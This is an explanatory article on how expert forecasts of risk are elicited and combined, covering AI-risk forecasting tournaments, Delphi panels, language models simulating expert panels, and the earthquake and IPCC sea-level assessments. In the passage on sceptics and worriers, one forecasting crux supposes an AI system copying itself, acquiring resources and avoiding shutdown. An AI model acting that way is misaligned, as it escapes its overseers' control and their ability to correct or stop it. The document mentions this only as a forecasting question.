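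Outcomes are also a weak test of very small probabilities, as the first section explained. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that at least one happens is 95%, and it is still 26% if each has a 0.1% chance. Most of the experiments described here used ten questions or fewer, so they can't show whether discussion helps people distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

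## Expert panels, from checkable questions to AI risk

Most people in those experiments answered questions outside their own field, whereas a regulator worried about cyberattacks would consult specialists. But specialists don't necessarily estimate risks better. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, cite a review of eight studies that compared experts' risk judgements with lay people's. None showed which group was more accurate. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves extra weight, but only where experts understand the causes at work. It is weakest where there is little history to learn from and nobody understands the causes well, as with many of the dangers AI might pose.

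One response is to test the experts first, on questions from their own field that have answers.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known way of doing this in a 1991 book. In his classical model, the organiser first asks the experts test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For a panel on AI and hacking, one question might be how many of 100 software flaws a model exploited in an unpublished test. Each expert gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of being below, a middle one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of being above. An expert who answers 10, 25 and 60 is 90% sure that the truth lies between 10 and 60.

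The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. Cooke measures how far the actual shares *s* depart from these expected shares *p* over *N* questions:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. (*D* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) A score close to 0 means the expert is almost certainly miscalibrated.

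An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also scores information:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here *rᵢ* is the share of the whole plausible range that each bin covers. Narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. Here is how three imaginary experts would do on 20 test questions, if their bins are symmetrical:

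| Expert | True answers in each bin | Share of the plausible range inside the expert's 90% range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.37 | 25% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 10% | 0.62 | 1.76 | 75% |
| C | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 5% | 0.0009 | 2.38 | 0 |

Expert C claimed to be 90% sure each time but was right on only 11 of the 20 questions. Expert B missed more often than A but gets three times A's weight, because B's ranges were five times narrower and the misses were still few enough that they could have been bad luck. The organiser then asks the question of interest and takes a weighted average, called a linear pool, of the experts' probability distributions, with weights based on their performance on the 20 questions.

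Judging these weights by the questions that produced them would be circular. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to score the result, and repeated this for every such split. They tested 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015, and in 26 of them the weighted pool got a higher combined score for calibration and information than an equal-weight pool. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen about once in a thousand times.

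The advantage came entirely from information, though. The weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight pools, but their calibration scores on the held-out questions were only about three-quarters as high. Equal weights could be better for someone planning for a catastrophe, who may care more that a range contains the truth than that it is narrow.

Critics also doubt that experts who do well on test questions will do well on the question of interest. As Rae and Alexander recount, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that the test mostly rewards skill at expressing uncertainty. A person who knows little about the field but is well calibrated may outrank a specialist who is more accurate but overconfident. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why it shouldn't carry over. Cross-validation can't settle this because it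 compares test questions with other test questions. The dispute matters more for AI than for most fields, since an organiser could easily write test questions about next month's benchmark scores but not about the likelihood of a catastrophe.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to improve experts' estimates before anyone combines them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss the estimates and the reasons for them as a group. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser combines only the second set. Experts don't have to agree on a figure, and those who found the discussion unconvincing can keep their original answers.

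For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The stated confidence lets the organiser compare cautious experts with bold ones. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 20 attacks and is 60% sure that the number lies between 10 and 40. To turn this into a 90% range, the organiser can multiply the distance from the best guess to each extreme by 90/60, which gives 5 to 50. Letting experts choose their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence.

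Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements of conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and scored the predictions once the results came in. The groups' average estimates were almost always more accurate than those of their individual members, and people's second estimates, made after discussion, were better than their first. The discussion helped partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice, but the results agree with those from Buenos Aires and the Good Judgment Project, where people also did well by talking and then answering privately.

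### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, ran a much longer discussion about much bigger risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, they saw another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

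The participants hardly persuaded each other. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that someone would build "powerful AI" by then, so they disagreed mainly about what would follow. Nobody can tell whether the small changes in their estimates made them more accurate, because the question won't have an answer for decades.

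Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions do have answers now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions, including four about AI. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that AI actually achieved:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
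| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. This does not show that the experts' 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk. The experts' readiness to expect rapid change made them less accurate on other subjects. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The four AI results also have much the same cause, unexpectedly fast progress in AI models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

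The institute also checked whether people who did well on the short-term questions held different views about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. Giving more weight to the best short-term forecasters, in the spirit of Cooke's method, would therefore have changed the group's estimate of extinction risk very little. A regulator can't use the tournament's scores to decide which side to believe, although short-term skill may still matter for long-term judgement.

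Pooling forecasts was more useful. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

### Sceptics and worriers look for a crux

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). They recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and had them discuss the subject for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Lohn used the initial medians in his example of belief and plausibility.

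The odds implied by the two medians differed by a factor of 333 at the start and 208 at the end, which narrowed the gap in log-odds by only about 8%. Pooling the estimates wouldn't have settled the disagreement either, because the result depends on the formula. The average of the final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point.

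The remaining disagreement was about how the world works. According to 80,000 Hours, sceptics tend to expect gradual change and think societies are resilient, while worried experts expect more abrupt shifts, and the two sides disagree about whether people can coordinate to regulate AI. Even the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI within a thousand years. Much of the dispute is about timing, which a negotiated figure for 2100 would have hidden.

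### How forecasts moved over nine months

Events seem to have moved people more than debate did. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025 it asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technologies, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. It repeated the question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times:

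| Group | 2025 average | 2026 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, though nobody tried to make them agree. The superforecasters moved further, as we would expect if they had noticed that AI was progressing faster than they had thought. But these are averages, and individual estimates moved in both directions. 15% of these participants raised their estimate by more than one point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

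We won't know whether the new answers are better until 2040, but the same survey includes forecasts that can be checked sooner. Experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a human about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than seven months of the year remained, so the forecast already looked too low.

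The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for dates and task lengths. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist by 2100 and, if it does, expected it by 2050. This result is complicated by the question's wording, which asked panel members to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Their answers are therefore forecasts about their colleagues' judgment as well as about AI. The institute had earlier revised its account of the panel's first results after a critic showed that the account misdescribed a question of this type.

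### Nine experts on ransomware

Questions about extinction or the importance of AI are a long way from what a model can do in a test. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect the two by breaking a danger into smaller parts. In their simplest terms,

yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

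The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered one scenario, in which moderately skilled criminals attack small companies with ransomware, locking each company's files until it pays. For each part of the formula, the organisers described five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, asked what would happen if the criminals had an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, giving two rounds of estimates with an online workshop in between.

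The experts disagreed most about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage), and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their probability estimates varied less, and no more for capable systems than for weak ones. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. But because the estimates are multiplied together, disagreements about quantities can dominate the final figure. If two experts agree on everything except that one expects three times as many attackers and twice as many attacks from each, their estimates of the total damage differ by a factor of six.

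Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. These correlations don't show who was right, because an outlier with a narrow range may know something the others don't. Some answers also appeared to contain mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, even though the question was about how much AI would add.

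To combine the estimates, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew every part of the formula from that person's answers. Each expert had an equal chance of being picked, so the result is a linear pool of nine complete views. This keeps each person's assumptions together, so the simulation doesn't combine one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of losses. A few high estimates can also raise the average a lot. The mean increase in damage was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results.

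The experts did move towards each other between rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a later reanalysis, reports that the experts' spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 on the paper's measure. We can't tell whether their estimates became more accurate, because the questions are about hypothetical AI systems and nobody knows the true answers. Future crime figures could provide a partial check. Murray and colleagues, describing the method, point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, there is reason to review the model. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and say that one purpose of publishing them is to let experts see where they disagree.

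### Language models as simulated experts

Each of the nine experts faced about 50 questions in each round, and the researchers had eight more scenarios to estimate, so they tried having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and it predicted a much smaller rise in total damage. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, as expected when one model plays all of them. They sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one, which makes no sense if the more capable system can do everything the weaker one can.

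Lorenz and Fritz examined simulated experts more thoroughly. Because nobody can check estimates of future risk directly, they looked for tests that any reliable estimator would have to pass. In one test, they asked a simulated panel to predict an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given a description of the system and the scores of other systems. On three benchmarks, panels simulated with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores would have produced errors of 12 to 20 points.

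Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether the panels were using the evidence. When they removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the predictions became almost useless. When they asked for scores on one benchmark without any supporting information, the errors were roughly three to four times larger, so the panels were reasoning from what they had read rather than remembering published scores from their training data. The panels were less good at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

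Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is much easier than predicting what criminals will do. For that, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare simulated panels with human ones. They gave both models the ransomware questions that the nine experts had answered. These are the medians from the second round for an AI system that could solve the hardest task, with the product of the two figures in the last column:

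| Source | Number of attackers | Attacks per attacker per year | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, but the two models differ enormously. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate had been lower than the humans' in the original study, and Opus 4.1's was far higher. An organiser who chose the model after seeing such results could obtain almost any answer. Giving one model several personalities doesn't solve this. Before discussion, different personalities on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the same personality on different models by 4.8. Discussion reduced the first difference to 0.5 points and the second only to 4.4. When members of a simulated panel agree, it may therefore only be because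 they run on the same model.

The most instructive failure came from a question about ransom payments. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts took the question to be about the amount paid by victims who pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel instead started from the average over all victims, paying or not:

30% × $550,000 = $165,000

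In the Opus panel, only one member had read the question as the humans did, and it estimated $575,000 for the weakest AI system. The feedback after the first round included the mean, $254,000, and a note that one expert was notably higher. That member then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. If the other four had kept their answers, this change would have lowered the panel's mean to $194,000, moving it further from an answer to the question as intended. The corresponding member of the GPT panel kept its estimate and suggested that the others had interpreted the question differently.

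In this case, unlike most, we can tell whether the changes between rounds improved the estimates, and in the Opus panel they did not. The example also shows why it is useful to record the first answers. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question and ran the panels again, and every member's first estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. No formula for pooling the final estimates would have revealed the mistake. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the spread in the first round, and the differences between models, as better signs of uncertainty than the spread in the final round.

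Lorenz and Fritz used the mean for most single figures and the median where estimates were very uneven. Models newer than the ones they tested may estimate better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI systems that by May 2026 were approaching the accuracy of the combined human forecasts on Metaculus, though still well behind its professional forecasters. Better forecasting of events with known outcomes would not by itself make different models agree about how many criminals will use AI.

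### 272 experts on 24 risks

Other researchers have chosen breadth over depth. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

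The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities (95% range 16.9% to 26.4%) and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates fell to 12% when the experts assumed practical, affordable safeguards.

These numbers rest on a broad definition of "catastrophic", which covers more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to things such as democracy or privacy. An expert who expects AI to cause more than $100 billion in losses from cybercrime but no deaths could reasonably give a high probability. The Persuasion Tournament used a much stricter definition, so its lower figures don't necessarily contradict these. The risks also overlap, so readers can't combine their probabilities as if they were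 independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion.

The researchers took the mean of the experts' estimates. This choice matters because, they report, the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the mean is 13.5%, which is above the 10% line, while the median is 5%. The published range of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the panel's mean and gives little indication of how far apart its members were. It also doesn't cover errors that most of the panel shares. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and the researchers acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

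Saeri and colleagues do not report in their main results how far the probabilities moved between rounds. Even a large movement wouldn't show that the estimates had become more accurate. The survey filled in each person's previous answers automatically, so some people may have kept their answers to avoid redoing the work. Forecasts of some harms, such as financial losses, will become partly checkable by 2030, although people may still dispute how much of a loss AI caused.

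Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for the disagreements their Delphi study left unresolved. The earlier attempt with sceptics and worriers gives little reason to expect agreement, but it identified which beliefs divided the two sides. Saeri and colleagues have also published their data, so a reader who distrusts the mean can calculate the median or examine the spread of answers.

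## How climate and earthquake assessments settled on a figure

Researchers who run an expert panel can publish a wide spread of answers without reconciling them. But a regulator deciding how much shaking a nuclear reactor must withstand needs a figure, and so does a government building sea walls. In both earthquake and climate assessment, official bodies had to turn conflicting estimates into one result, and critics attacked how those bodies handled the most alarming possibilities.

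### Two earthquake studies of the same reactors

In 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. Such earthquakes are rare there, so scientists have little data on how often to expect them. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes the two studies that followed. The NRC paid the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, to estimate the hazard at 69 reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also recommended that the nuclear industry do its own study, and a group of power companies then funded one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which covered 56 of the same sites.

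Both studies used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. For each source of earthquakes, this method multiplies two quantities, and then it adds up the results:

yearly frequency of strong shaking = Σ (earthquakes per year) × (chance that an earthquake shakes the site that hard)

Suppose a fault produces a magnitude 6 earthquake once in 1,000 years, and such an earthquake has a 10% chance of shaking the reactor at 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity) or more. The fault then adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of shaking that strong. Experts disagreed about both how often such earthquakes happen and how likely they are to shake the reactor that hard.

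Livermore asked 11 experts about the earthquakes and 5 others about the shaking, then ran the calculation for all 55 pairings. EPRI put its earthquake experts into six teams, and a few analysts at one consulting company chose and weighted three models of the shaking. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) reported in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, while their medians were much closer. Livermore's figures were higher. The U.S. Department of Energy (1992) pointed out that Livermore had used more models of shaking than EPRI, and that these covered a large range of opinion.

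One expert can account for most of the gap between a mean and a median. Suppose four of five experts put the yearly chance of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000:

| Fifth expert's estimate | Mean of the five | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

In a group of five experts, one estimate a thousand times higher than the others raises the mean 200-fold, while one a thousand times lower reduces it by only a fifth. Budnitz and colleagues write that in some studies one indefensibly high estimate had swamped the rest, producing a figure that nobody, including the expert who gave that estimate, thought represented the field.

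One response was to use medians. Savy, a Livermore scientist who applied the laboratory's method to a physics laboratory at Princeton, recommended the median estimates for design. But a median ignores the worried expert even if that expert is right, and the choice matters more as the shaking gets stronger. These are Livermore's revised estimates for the Arkansas site, from Sobel's tables:

| Shaking of at least | Mean, per year | Median, per year | Mean divided by median |
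|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05g | 1 in 790 | 1 in 1,900 | 2.4 |
| 0.25g | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 61,000 | 4.4 |
| 1g | 1 in 580,000 | 1 in 6 million | 10 |

### Why Livermore's estimates fell

Livermore went back to its experts in 1992 and 1993 and found a flaw in its original questions. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of different sizes occur with the formula

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*

where *N* is the yearly number of earthquakes at magnitude *m*. In the 1980s Livermore had asked each expert for *a* and *b*, and then for the uncertainty in each. Suppose an expert's uncertainty (one standard deviation) is 0.3 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*. If the two errors are unrelated, the uncertainty in log₁₀ *N* at magnitude 7 is

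√(0.3² + (7 × 0.1)²) = 0.76

which means that *N* could easily be six times too high or too low. But the errors are related. Small earthquakes are common enough to count, so the line has to pass close to the known number of them, and a steeper line must also start higher. If the line pivots at magnitude 3, the uncertainty at magnitude 7 is only

(7 − 3) × 0.1 = 0.4

or a factor of 2.5. The expert's best estimate is the same in both calculations, but the mean isn't. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in log₁₀ *N*), the mean is 4.7 times the median in the first calculation and 1.5 times in the second. Correcting the mistake would cut the mean to a third without changing anyone's best estimate.

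In the new interviews, Livermore asked the experts directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes, with a range for each. Every expert's uncertainty shrank, though their preferred values barely changed. Livermore also updated its estimates of the shaking. One expert had replaced the model he chose in the 1980s, a change that was likely to matter most at sites on rock. Sobel reports that the revision lowered the medians as well as the mean hazard, which fell at 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new earthquake rates alone lowered the mean by a factor of about 5.

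The revision brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's, although Livermore hadn't set out to explain the difference. Livermore's staff and experts presumably knew that the industry's figures were lower, so we can't rule out that this influenced the revision. But the flaw in the questions was real, and averaging the two organisations' results would have kept part of its effect.

Nobody has been able to check the revised figures against enough earthquakes to know how accurate they are. A record without strong shaking is only weak evidence here too. If the true annual chance of shaking above 0.2g were 1 in 10,000 at each of the 69 sites, and the sites were independent, the chance of no such shaking at any of them in 30 years would be 81%. If the true annual chance were ten times lower, it would be 98%.

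### The seismic committee's diagnosis

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Some of those involved wanted it to resolve the differences between the two studies. The committee decided it would be more useful to write a procedure for future studies, and Budnitz and the other members published it in 1997.

Their most important conclusion was that hazard studies had differed more because of how people ran them than because of the earth science. Nobody had clear responsibility for the combined result. Experts had too little time to question each other in person, and some felt little connection to the final figures. Organisers had often decided to weight everyone equally before they knew whether that made sense, and had shown experts too little of what their answers implied.

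Budnitz and colleagues also thought that organisers had been vague about what they wanted experts to agree on. They distinguished four kinds of consensus:

| What every expert accepts | How likely the committee thought it was |
|---|---|
| The same model, or the same value | Almost impossible on disputed questions |
| The same probability distribution | Difficult, but possible on some questions |
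| A distribution that represents the panel as a group | Easier |
| A distribution that represents the whole informed scientific community | Potentially the easiest, and the committee's aim |

A developer, a government institute and an evaluator who put the chance of some danger at 10%, 25% and 40% might never agree on a number. They might still all agree that well-informed people put it between 10% and 40%, with most near 25%. That would be an agreement about the state of opinion, so none of them would have to change their own estimate.

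The committee tried the idea in workshops on ground shaking. Experts who had discussed the evidence still disagreed about which single model they would use. But they gave remarkably similar answers when the organisers asked them to divide weight among all the models, which showed that much of the apparent conflict had come from asking each expert to choose only one.

### Who does the combining

The procedure makes an integrator, either one person or a small team, responsible for the result. On simple questions, a "technical integrator" reads the literature, consults experts if necessary, and makes their own estimate of the range of informed opinion. On the most disputed and important questions, a "technical facilitator/integrator" runs a formal panel and combines its members' judgements.

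Scientists usually defend their own theories, but on a formal panel they have to act as evaluators and judge every serious theory, including their rivals'. Outside advocates can present a model and answer questions about it. The evaluators give their own estimates and uncertainties, then estimate what the whole scientific community would conclude if it had seen the same evidence. An evaluator can therefore report that their own figure is lower than most of their colleagues' would be, which helps the integrator correct for an unrepresentative panel.

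The integrator can combine the experts' estimates by judgment instead of a fixed formula. Suppose two experts give different probability curves because one accepts a piece of evidence and the other thinks it irrelevant. If the integrator concludes that the evidence matters only for moderate values, she can draw a combined curve that follows one expert's at the low end and lies between the two elsewhere. She must publish both original curves, the experts' arguments and her own reasons, so readers get a single result and can still see the disagreement. The procedure also requires independent reviewers, preferably ones who follow the work from the start.

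This freedom is most controversial when one expert stands far apart from the rest. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that view a fifth of the total weight. If the panel agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would share it, the integrator may reduce its weight to 1%. In the earlier example with one estimate of 1 in 100, this would lower the mean from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 9,100, though the lone expert would still account for about nine-tenths of the mean.

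In practice, the integrator will mostly use this power to lower the result, because the committee advised against reducing an expert's weight when the estimate makes little difference to the final answer, and very low estimates rarely change it much. Reducing the weight of a high estimate removes an error if the estimate is baseless, but it hides a correct warning if the lone expert has noticed something that everyone else missed. To prevent this, the procedure treats experts as outliers only if they can't support their view with solid data or reasoning. But the integrator and the other panel members judge that reasoning, and they already disagree with it.

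### The procedure's record since 1997

The procedure has been popular with its users. National Academies Press' *Summary and Conclusions* reports that a National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's work and judged that it contributed substantially to hazard analysis. In the 1990s, the approach was used to study earthquake and volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed US nuclear-waste repository. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since published updated guidance that clarifies the terms and draws on recent studies. The former rivals also came to share their inputs. In 2012, after four years of joint work, EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC released one model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that it replaced the models that industry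 and government had used since the late 1980s.

It is much harder to say whether the estimates are more accurate. In *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) reviewed a decade of experience with the guidelines, drawing on workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers. They supported the procedure and recommended improvements, but acknowledged that the guidelines contain no measure of whether a study has captured the range of informed opinion, or whether any study could. Two of the five reviewers, David Boore and Kevin Coppersmith, had served on the original committee, so the review was not independent.

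The committee had aimed for stable results, ones that would last five to ten years unless important new data arrived. Stable estimates are useful to someone designing a reactor, but a stable estimate can be wrong, and so can a precise one. McGuire (2012), in *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America*, used the bootstrap to measure how uncertain the mean results of past studies were. This method repeatedly draws new samples from the existing answers to see how much the mean changes. It can show that a different selection of experts would have produced a different figure, but it can't detect a mistake that all the experts share.

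### Sea-level rise in the 2007 climate report

For its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, could calculate the sea-level rise from most causes: seawater expanding as it warms, mountain glaciers melting, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica melting at the surface. But the ice sheets also slide into the sea, and nobody could estimate well how much this would add. Parts of West Antarctica were changing much faster than the models had simulated, and a rapid collapse there could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia.

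Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, a 2013 study based partly on interviews with the scientists, set out four options that the authors had:

| Option | What readers would have seen |
|---|---|
| Use the existing ice-sheet models | A range with warnings about the models |
| Use several simpler methods | Several estimates, with a discussion of how credible each was |
| Present the calculable part as a probable minimum | A lower bound |
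| Assume that ice flow continues much as before | A range without any future acceleration |

The authors chose the last option and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. They had considered using several methods, which would have shown the disagreement, but much of the research was new and had not yet been peer reviewed.

They disclosed the omission. A passage that RealClimate (2007) reproduces warned that changes in ice flow could increase future sea-level rise, and that there was "no consensus on their magnitude". The summary also said that if the ice flow sped up in proportion to warming, the top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, and that larger values were possible. Adding 0.2 metres to the top of the headline range gives almost 0.8 metres, but a reader who used only the headline range would have unknowingly assumed that the ice would not accelerate.

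Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that this was a weakness of the whole approach. They wrote that policymakers fix on the numbers in a consensus report and overlook extreme possibilities that the consensus leaves out. In their view, agreement had been valuable when governments still doubted the basic science, but by 2007 governments needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed agreement. Michael Oppenheimer was himself a lead author of several IPCC reports, as IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* noted.

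Other scientists rejected the charge that a premature push for agreement had led the IPCC to understate the risk. In January 2008 *Science* published a letter accusing Oppenheimer and his co-authors of several misleading statements, according to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). Several of the IPCC report's authors later told researchers working with Brysse that they had made the best judgement possible with the available evidence.

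The authors had no reliable basis for a single best estimate of the ice flow, and an invented number could have been worse than none. But they could have labelled the range a minimum without knowing the missing quantity. Scientists soon tried to set rough limits. RealClimate (2008) describes a study by Pfeffer and colleagues that used simple calculations about the glaciers that drain the ice sheets. Some individual estimates from this period reached two metres.

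The IPCC began including rapid changes in ice flow in its projections with its 2013 report, which gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres of sea level rise by 2100 for the highest emissions. The 2021 report gave 0.63 to 1.01 metres for a similar scenario. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres, outside the likely range, could not be ruled out. This gives planners a central range and a separate warning without requiring scientists to agree on how probable the extreme case is.

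### Agreement among scientists and approval by governments

Scientists and governments take part in IPCC reports at different stages. This matters because people often blame the IPCC's caution on governments, which have a stake in the findings. Herrando-Pérez (2019) explains how scientists write the chapters and technical summaries. Contributing authors supply text and data, and lead authors combine this material and respond to reviewers. Government delegates then go through the separate summary for policymakers line by line and must all approve the wording, with lead authors present to check it against the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating each sentence.

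Brysse and colleagues attribute the treatment of the ice sheets to the scientists, pointing to how the IPCC handled uncertainty and which people worked on the question. The warning that there was no consensus also cites two chapters, so delegates did not invent it during the final negotiation. The sea-level case is therefore mainly evidence about how experts behave when they must agree among themselves.

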